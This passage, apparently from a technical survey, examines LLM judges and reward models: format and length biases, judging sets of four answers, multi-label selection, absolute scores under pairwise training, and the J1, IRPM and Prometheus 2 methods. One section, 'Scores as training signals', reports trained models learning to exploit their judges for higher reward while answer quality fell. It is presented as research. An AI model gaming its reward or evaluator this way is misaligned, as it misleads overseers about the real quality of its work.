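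A lack of position bias is also weak evidence that a judge applies the criterion. The five judges in Soumik's study had almost none on identical answers, but several strongly preferred other surface features. Soumik gave them pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, lists or similar formatting. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of verdicts for the formatted answer exceeded its share for the plain one by 0.76. The difference was 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. These figures average over both positions, so position bias can't explain them.

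Better readability doesn't seem to explain the preference for formatted answers either. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judge models chose it 73–97% of the time.

Some judges also favoured padding. When one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, Llama 3.3-70B favoured the longer one by 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.40, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. The judges could still recognise missing content, since all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time when Soumik had cut the shorter one off.

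## Judging more than two answers and assigning several labels

Most preference data comes in pairs, but people may need a judge to pick the best of sixteen answers or mark every acceptable one. Judges usually score lower on these tasks than on pairs. Part of the drop is arithmetic, as in the earlier example with three pasta answers, and that part can be large with four answers.

### How far accuracy should fall with four answers

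Suppose a judge prefers the correct answer in 70% of pairs. To find the one correct answer among four, it has to place that answer above three incorrect ones. If the three comparisons were independent, it would succeed about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

When a judge chooses among four answers, the three comparisons between the correct answer and its rivals aren't independent, because the correct answer is in all of them. A judge that underrates it against one rival will probably underrate it against the others too. A judge that ranks the four answers at random gets 50% of pairs right and picks the correct answer 25% of the time, whereas independent comparisons would give 12.5%.

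The table shows how much the expected score depends on where the 70% comes from.

| How the judge gets 70% of pairs right | Correct answer chosen from four |
|---|---|
| Three independent comparisons | 34% |
| The same advantage over every rival, as in the Plackett-Luce model | 44% |
| Certain on 40% of questions, guesses on the rest | 55% |

In the second row, the odds of beating each rival are 7 to 3, which gives 7 / (7 + 3 + 3 + 3). Without any assumptions, a judge that scores 70% on pairs could score anywhere from 10% to 70% on sets of four, so a score of 50% is unremarkable. A score well below what the judge's own pairwise verdicts on the same answers imply would be evidence of overfitting.

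### Pairs and sets of four in RMGAP

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 combinations of model and scoring method on sets of four answers that differ in style. Each answer has its own prompt, written so that only that answer is suitable. In a set about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise definition for legal documents, and another asks for an explanation that will hold teenagers' attention at a safety workshop.

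In this design, every answer is right for one prompt and wrong for three others, so a model that used a shallow rule, such as always preferring the longest answer, would score 50% on pairs and 25% on sets of four. RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar reward model, scored 50.0% and 25.2%, no better than if it had ignored the prompts or guessed.

The table gives results for some of the stronger judges and for a small model with three scoring methods. "Same ranking" is the share of cases in which a judge put all four answers in the same order across three phrasings of a request.

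| Judge | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks the list | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, scores from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks the list | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of "yes" | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ranks the list | 58.2% | 36.8% | 1.6% |
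| Qwen2.5-7B, scores from 1 to 10 | 43.8% | 20.0% | – |

The scalar model's drop from 70.0% on pairs to 49.2% on sets of four can't be format overfitting, because both figures come from the same scores. The model is right on a pair if the suitable answer scores higher than the other, and right on a set of four if that answer scores higher than all three others. The listwise judges didn't change format either, since no judge in these rows answered a pairwise prompt. They ranked four answers in one reply, and Zhou and Li converted the ranks into scores from 4 to 1 and used those to compute both accuracies.

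Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on pairs could fall below 50% when it graded answers in whole numbers because ties count as errors. It did far better when the grade was its probability of answering "yes" to whether an answer was good. This fits the earlier evidence that a written grade loses information.

The large listwise judge is as accurate as the scalar model but much less consistent: its rankings are identical 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the scalar model. Zhou and Li attribute this to the difficulty of producing one of 24 possible orders in a single pass. Their measure is also very strict, because the prompt singles out one answer and gives no reason to prefer any order among the other three. A judge that always put the right answer first and ordered the rest at random would have perfect accuracy, but its three rankings would match only 1 time in 36.

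The study shuffled the answers before showing them to the listwise judges, so position bias, which can't affect a scalar model, may also have lowered the listwise figures. The 16% therefore shows that the full rankings are unstable, but it doesn't measure how often a new phrasing changes the winner.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of how well a judge chooses among four answers. Its 1,865 prompts cover six areas and come mostly from real conversations with chatbots. In five of the areas, only one of the four answers is right, so guessing scores 25%.

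Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on this four-answer test than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs. The questions are different and meant to be harder, but the additional wrong answers could account for much of the gap. A model that picks the right answer in 90% of pairs, and favors it by the same odds over every wrong answer, should pick it from four answers 75% of the time.

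Malik and colleagues list RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores for 17 reward models they trained. The equal-advantage formula predicts each model's RewardBench 2 score from its RewardBench score to within about six points. For one model that scored 88.9% on RewardBench, the formula predicts 73% on RewardBench 2, and the model scored about 73%. The close match is partly luck, because the two benchmarks use different questions, but it shows that little of a 20-point drop needs a special explanation.

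Malik and colleagues ran each generative judge on the benchmark in two formats, asking it either to pick the best of four answers or to rate each answer separately from 1 to 10. They reported only the better result for each judge, so readers can't see how much the results depend on format.

### Training on rankings

The dependence between comparisons also matters in training. For InstructGPT, an early chat-style model from OpenAI, people ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one prompt could yield 6 to 36 training examples.

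*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that shuffling these pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. Each answer appeared in K − 1 pairs, so with nine answers the model trained on the same text eight times. OpenAI's researchers fixed this by processing all pairs from a prompt together. The model then scored each answer once, and a single update used the average loss over all the pairs:

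$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$$

Accuracy on unseen data improved greatly, and training took less compute. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the average also stops prompts with many answers from dominating the loss, and describes this grouping as the usual practice today.

InstructGPT's problem was ordinary overfitting to repeated text. Its reward model scored one answer at a time both before and after the fix, so this isn't evidence that training on pairs teaches a model to judge only pairs. Repetition isn't always harmful. Malik and colleagues found that a second pass over the data raised one reward model's average score from 60.0 to 63.5, but at a higher learning rate it lowered the score from 55.6 to 52.9.

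Developers can also train on the ranking itself. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) compares this with training on every pair and with training on only the best and worst answers, and finds that training on the ranking generalises best. The models in that study were learning to write answers, though, so the result may not hold for judges.

### Choosing from a list through repeated comparisons

A judge trained on pairs can evaluate a longer list of answers by comparing two at a time. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. The first picks a random answer from the list as a reference, compares every other answer with it in both orders, and ranks them by their average probability of winning. The second searches for the best answer by comparing the best one so far with the next and keeping the winner.

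GRAM is a generative judge that first learns to write pairs of answers to a prompt, without labels, and then learns from labelled pairs. In one experiment it chose from up to 244 answers, and a separate reward model rated its choices. When ordinary reward models chose from more than about 50 answers, the ratings of their choices began to fall, but GRAM largely avoided this. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of a successor that also writes out its reasoning. The successor continued to perform well as the number of answers grew, on maths, knowledge and coding questions with checkable answers.

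A judge that is good at comparing two answers can evidently help with long lists if each prompt still contains only two answers. These experiments don't test how GRAM would respond to the whole list in one prompt.

The search introduces its own order effect, even if the judge has no position bias. Suppose the judge picks the better answer in 70% of comparisons, with independent errors. The best of four answers is then chosen 70% of the time if it comes last, because it needs to win only one comparison, but only 34% of the time if it comes first, because it needs to win three. A knockout tournament is fairer, since every answer needs two wins and the best one has a 49% chance wherever it starts. GRAM's developers also mention splitting the list this way, though mainly for speed.

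Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose models compare every pair of answers in sets of four from RewardBench 2. In 5–9% of sets, the verdicts formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Coin flips would produce cycles in about 62% of sets, so these judges' verdicts usually fit a single ranking. But when a cycle includes the top answers, the winner of a search for the best answer depends on where the search starts.

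Liu and colleagues remove the verdicts that conflict most with a single ranking, then use the rest as rewards for training another model. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 49.1 before training. It scored 48.4 after training with pointwise rewards, 49.4 with listwise, 51.6 with pairwise and 52.9 with the cleaned pairwise rewards. Uncleaned pairwise rewards beat listwise ones by 2.2 points, about twice the error on each score. But on the opening questions of MT-Bench, pointwise rewards beat the uncleaned pairwise ones.

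Showing the judge all the answers at once can work well when the list is short. In a small trial for *Looks Right, Works Right* (2026), a benchmark of AI-built mobile apps, pairwise judging took 60 calls and had noticeable position bias, while listwise judging took 9. In the full study, the listwise judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with people on the best version 83.6% of the time.

### Errors that grow with the number of options

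In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open models questions with one correct option and between 4 and 159 wrong ones. The tasks included finding a relevant passage and choosing a medical diagnosis, but not judging answers written by other models. Accuracy fell on every dataset as the number of options grew. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy but didn't stop the decline.

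Longer prompts explain only part of this. When Lin and colleagues kept the options fixed and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2 points on HotpotQA but fell by up to 8.5 points on the medical questions.

They also found that the probability of the correct option fell sharply as the list grew, while that of the most probable wrong option stayed fairly stable. They interpret this as a collapse of confidence in the correct option. But a judge whose score for each option stayed fixed could produce a similar pattern, because it would divide its probability among more options, and the best of 159 wrong options usually scores higher than the best of four.

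The drift towards early options is harder to explain away. A judge that gave each option a fixed score would choose the same one in any order. But as lists grew, the models increasingly chose options near the start, and they were less likely to find the correct option when it was moved towards the end. Reversing the option numbers didn't remove the drift, so it isn't just a preference for low numbers.

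With 160 options, splitting the list into small groups and having the winners compete recovered about 20 points of Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy. Combining the model's choices from several shuffled orders also recovered about 20 points. The model could therefore often recognise the correct option even when it failed to pick it from the full list.

This is count bias in the sense of an error caused by the number of options. It's unclear how much it affects judges, which usually see far fewer answers, each much longer than a typical option. GPT-4o favoured earlier answers in lists of six or seven, as the previous section described, but its direct rankings were still more accurate than its pairwise verdicts.

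### Several correct answers

RewardBench 2 has 102 prompts with more than one correct answer, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. A good reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer without strongly preferring one of the seven.

The benchmark checks both the order of the scores and the gaps between them. Suppose a model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" 5 and 4.5, and the wrong answer "pink" 2. Both correct answers score higher than the wrong one, and the gap between "green" and "pink" (2.5) is larger than the gap between the correct answers (0.5). If the scores were 9, 4 and 3, the order would still be correct, but the gap between the correct answers (5) would be larger than the gap between "green" and "pink" (1). Another model trained on such scores would learn to answer "red" every time.

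Training on pairs doesn't prevent a reward model from treating equally good answers alike, even though every pair has a winner and the loss always pushes the two scores apart. One reward model trained on pairs and built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 87.6 on these prompts, while two others trained on pairs, of about the same size but built on versions of Tulu 3, scored 62.8 and 64.0. The starting model seems to matter a great deal.

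### Marking every correct option

A judge that has to mark all acceptable answers must also decide how many there are. The other kind of count bias is a tendency to select too many or too few. The main evidence comes from *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which tested 27 general-purpose models on 1,604 questions about topics including law, biomedicine and toxic language. Each question had at least two correct options. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

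The best model, OpenAI's o3, selected exactly the right set on 41.8% of questions. A mistake on any one option makes the whole set wrong, so a model can score this low even if it judges most options correctly. For example, a model that classified each of ten options correctly 92% of the time, independently, would get the whole set right only 43% of the time.

Most models selected too few options. Llama 3.1 70B selected about one too few per question. About 90% of its selections were correct, but it found only 61% of the correct options. No model selected the right number of options on more than 48% of questions. GPT-4.1 selected almost exactly the right number on average, but only because the questions where it selected too many offset those where it selected too few.

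When Xu and colleagues told three models how many correct options each question had, the average share of perfect answers rose from 33.0% to 54.0%. Knowing the number would help anyone, since it rules out most combinations. But it also removes the need for a cutoff, because a model that ranks the options well can pick that many from the top. Telling the models the average number across the benchmark instead lowered the share from 33.0% to 27.3%.

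The researchers suspect that models choose too few options because most of their training and tests involve questions with one right answer. That would be similar to format overfitting, but the researchers didn't train any models to check. People without expert knowledge also chose too few options, by 0.6 per question, so single-answer training may not be the only cause.

Whether a model selects too many or too few options can also depend on how the question is put, so a count error in one format doesn't show that the model is generally strict or lenient. When the researchers counted every option whose probability passed a threshold as selected, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B chose 1.3 too few options on average. When they asked a separate yes/no question about each option, its count was off by 5.7 on average, mostly because it said "yes" far too often. It found 90% of the correct options this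 way, but only 40% of its selections were correct.

Small models did better at assigning several labels when the task was turned into repeated single choices. The model picks one option, the program removes it from the list, and the model picks again. After the first pick, "none of the above" becomes an option. The process stops when the model chooses that option or when the probability of its latest pick passes a set threshold. Qwen2.5-14B got 27.8% of label sets exactly right this way, compared with 6.3% with a simple probability threshold and 25.6% with yes/no questions. As with GRAM's searches, the model did better when the new task was presented as a more familiar one.

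### One impression behind several ratings

When a judge rates several qualities at once, its rating of one may affect its ratings of the others. Psychologists call this the halo effect. In the pasta example, a judge that rates answer C highly for thoroughness might also rate it highly for correctness, although the answer is wrong.

Good answers tend to be good in several ways, so a judge can give similar ratings across qualities without a halo. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered study of essay scoring, therefore measures the correlation between ratings that remains after accounting for real differences between essays. This correlation averaged 0.26 across the judge models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, which is some sign of a halo that varies a lot between judges.

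The study finds no credible evidence that judge models have a stronger halo than trained human raters, but it leaves the question open because the measure depends heavily on the statistical method. For the same human raters, the measured halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

A common precaution is to ask the judge about one quality at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) takes this precaution in its main method. In its second mode, the judge reads the whole rubric but still gives a separate verdict on each criterion. Asking separate questions keeps earlier verdicts out of the prompt, but the judge still reads the whole answer each time, so a strong overall impression could affect every rating.

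### Missing tests on trained judges

Almost all the evidence on long lists, multiple correct options and halo effects comes from general-purpose models. It shows that these tasks are difficult, but not whether training on pairs makes a judge worse at them. Flex-Judge is one of the few trained judges tested on a list format it hadn't been trained on. It learned from single grades and pairs, and could then rank batches of answers.

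Some studies leave out the most informative cases. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) asks judges to pick the best of four answers from RewardBench 2 but drops the 102 prompts with several correct answers, because the format allows only one winner. Those prompts would be a good test of a judge trained on pairs if the judge were allowed to mark every correct answer.

Seeing all the answers also doesn't guarantee that a model will compare them. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) cites work on search engines. In that work, ordinary training may not have taught a model to make full use of the other passages it was shown, while training that accounted for duplicates encouraged it to do so. According to the paper, earlier research leaves it unclear whether training on relations between candidates changes the gap between scoring them separately and scoring them together.

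A direct test would have one language model judge the same answers in pairs and in sets of four, both before and after training on pairs. If training improved its pairwise verdicts but its accuracy on sets of four fell further below what those verdicts imply, the judge would have overfitted to pairs. Repeating the test with the answers shuffled would show how much of the shortfall came from position bias.

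## Whether training on pairs produces usable absolute scores

People also use judges trained on pairs to score a single answer on its own. Whether that score is usable depends on what it is used for. Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt only requires the right order. Applying a pass mark, such as showing users only answers that score above 5, requires scores that mean the same thing on every prompt. Pair labels give the order, but they contain no direct information about where to set a pass mark.

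### What pairs leave open

The Bradley-Terry loss stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, as the example with scores of 102, 101 and 100 showed. The amount can also differ from one prompt to the next. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, and add an offset *c*(*x*) that depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

For two answers to the same prompt, the offset cancels:

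$$r'(x, y_A) - r'(x, y_B) = r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B)$$

The loss depends only on this difference, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, conclude that pairwise training leaves the offset undetermined.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers about pasta 2 and 1, and two wrong answers about tides 12 and 11. If the labelled winner has the higher score in each pair, the loss is 0.31 on both pairs. A pass mark of 5 would reject a correct and complete answer about pasta and accept both wrong answers about tides. Further training on pairs like these would not penalize this mistake, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair.

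Training on ratings produces usable absolute scores. If the loss is the squared difference between the model's score and a human rating, an offset that moves a prompt's scores away from its ratings increases the loss.

The offset does no harm when a judge picks the best of several answers to one prompt. It also cancels in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward. It matters when someone filters a dataset covering many prompts or blocks answers that fall below a standard. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, makes the related point that pairwise win rates can't support a safety threshold on their own.

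### Pass marks in practice

A trained model still has some offset for each prompt, and that offset need not be arbitrary. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a flaw that lowers an answer's score on one prompt will probably lower scores on others too.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether these offsets carry useful information. They took 378 prompts from the HelpSteer dataset, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, three trained on pairs and three on ratings, they pooled all 1,512 answers and kept the 30% that the model scored highest. The kept answers had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the model. Random selection would average 2.83 and perfect selection 3.73.

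They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for twelve other answers to the same prompt. This removes much of the offset without changing the order of answers to any prompt. The selected answers got worse for all six models, by 0.15 to 0.33 points for those trained on pairs and by 0.07 to 0.15 for those trained on ratings. The models trained on pairs had evidently learned something about which prompts had better answers, although their loss did not require it.

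But the offsets also contain a lot that is unrelated to quality. In HelpSteer2, a later dataset, average human ratings hardly differ between prompts, yet differences between prompts accounted for an estimated 34–64% of the variation in the six models' scores. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, used as judges, were 46% and 50%, so the problem isn't specific to training on pairs.

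General-purpose judges can have other problems with absolute scores. Sood reanalysed 480 answers that GPT-4.1-nano had scored and found that 61% had received exactly 0.85. The scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with GPT-5's.

The share of answers that passed a fixed cutoff also changed with the data. A cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26–35% in the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46–60% of the answers in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect better answers, since those in HelpSteer2 come from different sources. Still, reusing the cutoff on HelpSteer2 would have meant accepting far more answers than intended.

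Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested what training on ratings adds by training small models on the same rated answers with and without each prompt's average rating in the loss. A model trained without the average learns only from differences within a prompt, as in training on pairs. At 1.7 billion parameters, that model was slightly better at ordering answers to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected from the pool were rated 0.12 points lower.

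In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without pairs. They used about 186,000 real chatbot answers and placed each on one of four levels, from rejection to satisfaction, based on the user's next message. On 948 other answers, they measured how often an answer that satisfied its user scored higher than one that didn't, comparing answers across all prompts. Their model clearly beat reward models trained on pairs.

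That test favoured their model, because its labels came from the same source and process as the training data. In the *Poolwise* experiment, the 8-billion-parameter WildReward model selected answers with an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the other six models, so its advantage across prompts didn't carry over to HelpSteer.

### Anchoring the scale

A few absolute labels can make scores learned from pairs more meaningful. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives a probability to each score from 1 to 9. Training on a pair raises the probability that the winner's score is higher than the loser's, which pushes winners towards 9 and losers towards 1. This would lower pasta answer B's score whenever it lost to A, even though B is correct. The remedy is to label some answers as good, normal or bad, and train the model to score them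 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively.

The researchers tested this on 100 answers that experts chose as clearly good and 100 they chose as clearly bad. A 32-billion-parameter model trained only on pairs already scored most of the good answers above 5 and most of the bad ones below 5. Training with the quality labels as well moved the scores to 7–9 for good answers and 1–3 for bad ones. It also cut the model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and how often it is right, from 10.6% to 5.2%.

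So the model had a rough absolute scale before training on any quality labels, at least for extreme cases. Some of this may come from what the language model had already learned about numbers, since it writes its scores as ordinary digits. A scalar reward model lacks this starting point because its output has no meaning before reward training.

Another option is to compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the Bradley-Terry model does not require both answers to come from the same prompt. If answer *y*₁ belongs to prompt *x*₁ and answer *y*₂ to prompt *x*₂, the difference in their scores includes *c*(*x*₁) − *c*(*x*₂), so the offsets no longer cancel. Enough of these comparisons would put the scores for all prompts on one scale, and a few rated answers could then fix its level.

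The paper recommends such pairs for a different reason. Under its assumptions, answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes them easier to label correctly. In practice, though, labeling them can be hard because it requires comparing different kinds of answers, such as a good poem and a good proof.

### J1: the same pairs, two kinds of judge

Judges can also learn from pairs to write a score for a single answer. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained pairwise and pointwise judges on the same 22,000 pairs, starting from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. About 17,000 of the pairs came from real chatbot prompts. For these, a model produced the worse answer by altering the user's instruction and answering the altered version. The other 5,000 pairs each contained a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem.

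All the judges wrote out their reasoning and were trained with reinforcement learning. The pairwise judge got a reward of 1 for naming the better answer. The pointwise judge saw the two answers in separate prompts and scored each from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.1. It got a reward of 1 if the better answer had the higher score. Scores of 9 and 8 earned the same reward as 2 and 1, so the judge got no direct training from the pairs on what an 8 should mean.

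The table shows results on PPE Correctness, which pairs answers to questions with checkable solutions, and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs. "Correct" is position-consistent accuracy, which for a pointwise judge is the share of pairs in which the better answer scored strictly higher. "Undecided" means that a pairwise judge changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, or that a pointwise judge gave both answers the same score.

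| Judge | PPE: correct | PPE: undecided | JudgeBench: correct | JudgeBench: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8B pairwise** | | | | |
| Before judge training | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Trained on one order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Rewarded only if right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
| **8B pointwise** | | | | |
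| Before judge training | 42.9% | 25.1% | 46.3% | 26.9% |
| Trained | 53.8% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 8.0% |
| **70B** | | | | |
| Pairwise, trained on both orders | 61.2% | 21.9% | 60.0% | 20.6% |
| Pointwise, trained | 65.0% | 13.7% | 60.0% | 16.6% |

The pointwise judges did better everywhere except on JudgeBench at 70 billion parameters, where the two formats tied. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that pointwise judges are better by this stricter measure.

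However, the measure is stricter for pairwise judges. A pairwise judge that guesses gets only 25%, while a pointwise judge that assigns random scores without ties gets 50%. A fairer comparison averages the pairwise judge's accuracy over both orders and gives the pointwise judge half credit for ties. By this measure, the best 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge gets 58.3% on PPE Correctness and the pointwise judge gets 58.5%. At 70 billion parameters, the figures are 72.6% and 71.9%. On JudgeBench, the pointwise judge is about 3 points ahead at 8 billion parameters and about 2 points behind at 70 billion. Neither format is clearly more accurate, but the pointwise judges leave fewer pairs undecided.

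Training improved the 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge by 10.9 points on PPE Correctness, but by only about 3 points with the same half credit for ties. Much of what the judge learned was to stop giving both answers the same score. The pairwise judge's average accuracy rose by about 4 points, so the pairs were about as useful for teaching single scores as for teaching comparisons.

Rewarding only order-stable verdicts made the judge more consistent but no better at telling which answer was correct. On PPE Correctness, the share of pairs where swapping the answers reversed the verdict fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, but average accuracy went from 58.8% to 58.3%, and the share judged wrongly in both orders rose from about 24% to 27%. Whitehouse and colleagues report this variant only for the smaller model, so the comparison at 70 billion parameters may not include the most consistent pairwise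 judge they could have trained.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge to score both answers in one reply. Its scores clustered around a few values, and its gaps between better and worse answers were larger than the pointwise judge's. They attribute this to the pairwise judge's ability to contrast the two answers directly. The size of a gap therefore depends on the format even when the training pairs are the same, so a 3-point lead from one judge can't be treated as equivalent to a 3-point lead from the other.

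Averaging the larger pointwise judge's scores over 32 runs raised its accuracy on PPE Correctness from 65.0% to 74.8%. Breaking its ties at random would have raised accuracy only to about 72%, so the averages contain information that a single score loses. The larger pairwise judge reached 73.7% with a majority vote over 32 runs.

These results are good evidence that a judge can learn from pairs to assess answers one at a time. The pointwise judge never saw the two answers together, so it couldn't have relied on comparing them or on their order. But it may have learned something narrower than quality, such as whether an answer matches the question. Most of the worse answers in training responded to an altered instruction, so a judge could often spot them with that check alone.

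J1 is weaker evidence on format overfitting, because Whitehouse and colleagues tested the pairwise judge only on comparing two answers and the pointwise judge only on scoring single ones. The results show that pair labels can train a judge for either format, but not that a judge trained to choose between answers can also score them. Both tests also compare answers to the same prompt, so they don't show whether an answer scored 8 on one prompt is as good as an answer scored 8 on another.

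### IRPM: comparing groups of scores

IRPM, Song and colleagues' method, also trains a pointwise judge on pairs, but it compares groups of scores. The judge writes four critiques of each answer in a pair, and each critique ends in a score from 0 to 10. Suppose the better answer gets 8, 7, 7 and 5, and the worse one gets 7, 6, 6 and 5. Each of the better answer's scores earns a reward of +1 if it is above the worse answer's mean of 6, so the first three earn +1 and the 5 earns −1. The worse answer's scores earn +1 if they are below the better answer's mean of 6.75. When people have marked one answer as much better, the better answer's scores must be a full point above the other mean, and the worse answer's scores a full point below it.

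Song and colleagues compared IRPM with two other methods, using the same 21,000 human-labelled pairs and 32-billion-parameter language model for all three. Averaged over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a scalar Bradley-Terry model scored 71.6%, IRPM 77.1% and a pairwise generative judge 77.7%. The pairwise judge did better than IRPM on RM-Bench (84.3% against 79.6%), but IRPM did better on JudgeBench (74.6% against 71.1%). As with J1, learning to score single answers reduced overall accuracy little, if at all.

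IRPM and the scalar model learned from the same pairs, so the labels can't explain IRPM's lead. Writing a critique before scoring probably explains part of it. When Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version to give only a score, its average fell by 2.4 points.

Ties were again common. The 32-billion-parameter judge gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of pairs. Averaging two scores reduced this to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%. Averaging eight scores also raised accuracy across four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%. Ties already counted as half correct, so resolving all of them correctly would have added 4.1 points, slightly less than the 4.2-point gain. Averaging must therefore also have corrected some wrong orderings.

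Training can collapse when the reward depends on the size of the gap between two scores, as it did in one variant of IRPM. Instead of +1 or −1, this variant used the Bradley-Terry probability, σ(*s*₁ − *s*₂), as the reward, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores of the better and worse answers. This reward keeps growing as the scores move apart, even when their order is already right, and the scores drifted towards the extremes. Song and colleagues also attribute the collapse partly to GRPO's rescaling of rewards, which can amplify small differences. Rewards based only on order avoided the collapse, but they don't determine what each score means.

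Song and colleagues claim only that IRPM's scores are comparable between responses to the same prompt, which is enough for use as a reward in GRPO. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with IRPM's scores as the reward raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 47.9% to 54.0%, or to 56.6% when each reward was the average of four scores. MMLU-Pro questions have known answers, so the gain reflects better answers and not just higher scores from a judge.

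### Scores as training signals

A high score from a judge can be misleading when there is no known answer to check it against. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the reference judge. Its verdicts served as training labels for smaller judges, whose own verdicts then served as rewards for training other models. The reference judge graded the results.

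In both formats, models trained against judges that gave verdicts without reasoning earned higher and higher rewards, while their grades from the reference judge eventually fell. With reasoning judges, the reference judge's grades rose too, again in both formats. But when the researchers read the Llama-3.1-8B models' outputs, they found that the models had learned to exploit judges instead of answering well.

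These outputs also worked on a judge not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline, the model trained against a pointwise reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing and 39.1% on hard prompts. The model trained against a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% and 86.2%, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% scored by OpenAI's far stronger o3. The pairwise judge was twice the size of the pointwise one, so the gap on hard prompts may not be due to the format.

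The undetermined offset can't explain this failure, because the pointwise judge had learned from absolute scores between 0 and 9, and GRPO would have cancelled any offset anyway. The judges had also learned their labels well. On ordinary answers, the pairwise reasoning judge matched the reference judge's choice 94.8% of the time. The reference judge also gave the exploiting outputs high grades, so the smaller judges may have learned its standard, including its weaknesses.

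## Training one judge on several formats

J1 used the same pairs to train one judge for comparing answers and another for scoring them singly. Other developers train a single judge for both tasks, and often for more. Such a judge might learn one standard of quality and apply it in every format, or it might learn separate skills, such as one habit for picking "A" or "B" and another for picking a number from 1 to 5. Good results in every trained format are consistent with both possibilities, so a better test is a format left out of training, because a judge with separate skills would have none for it.

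### Averaging the weights of two judges

In *Prometheus 2*, the best-known early attempt, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) started from Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, both now old. They trained one copy of each model to grade single answers from 1 to 5 and another to choose between two answers, then merged the two copies.

Both copies have the same list of weights, the numbers that determine what a model does, but training has given them slightly different values. The simplest merge averages them:

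$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{grades}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pairs}}$$

If a weight is 0.30 in the grading judge and 0.50 in the pairwise judge, an α of 0.5 makes it 0.40 in the merged judge, which gets no further training. The final judges used a variant called DARE-linear, which discards a random share of the changes made in training and scales up the rest before averaging.

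The table gives averages over three tests of each kind. Grades are correlations with GPT-4's grades, and pairs are agreement with human choices.

| Judge training | Mistral-7B: grades | Mistral-7B: pairs | Mixtral-8x7B: grades | Mixtral-8x7B: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Grades only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Pairs only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
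| Both together | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Training on the combined data made both models worse at grading than training on grades alone. Merging beat every other method in both formats.

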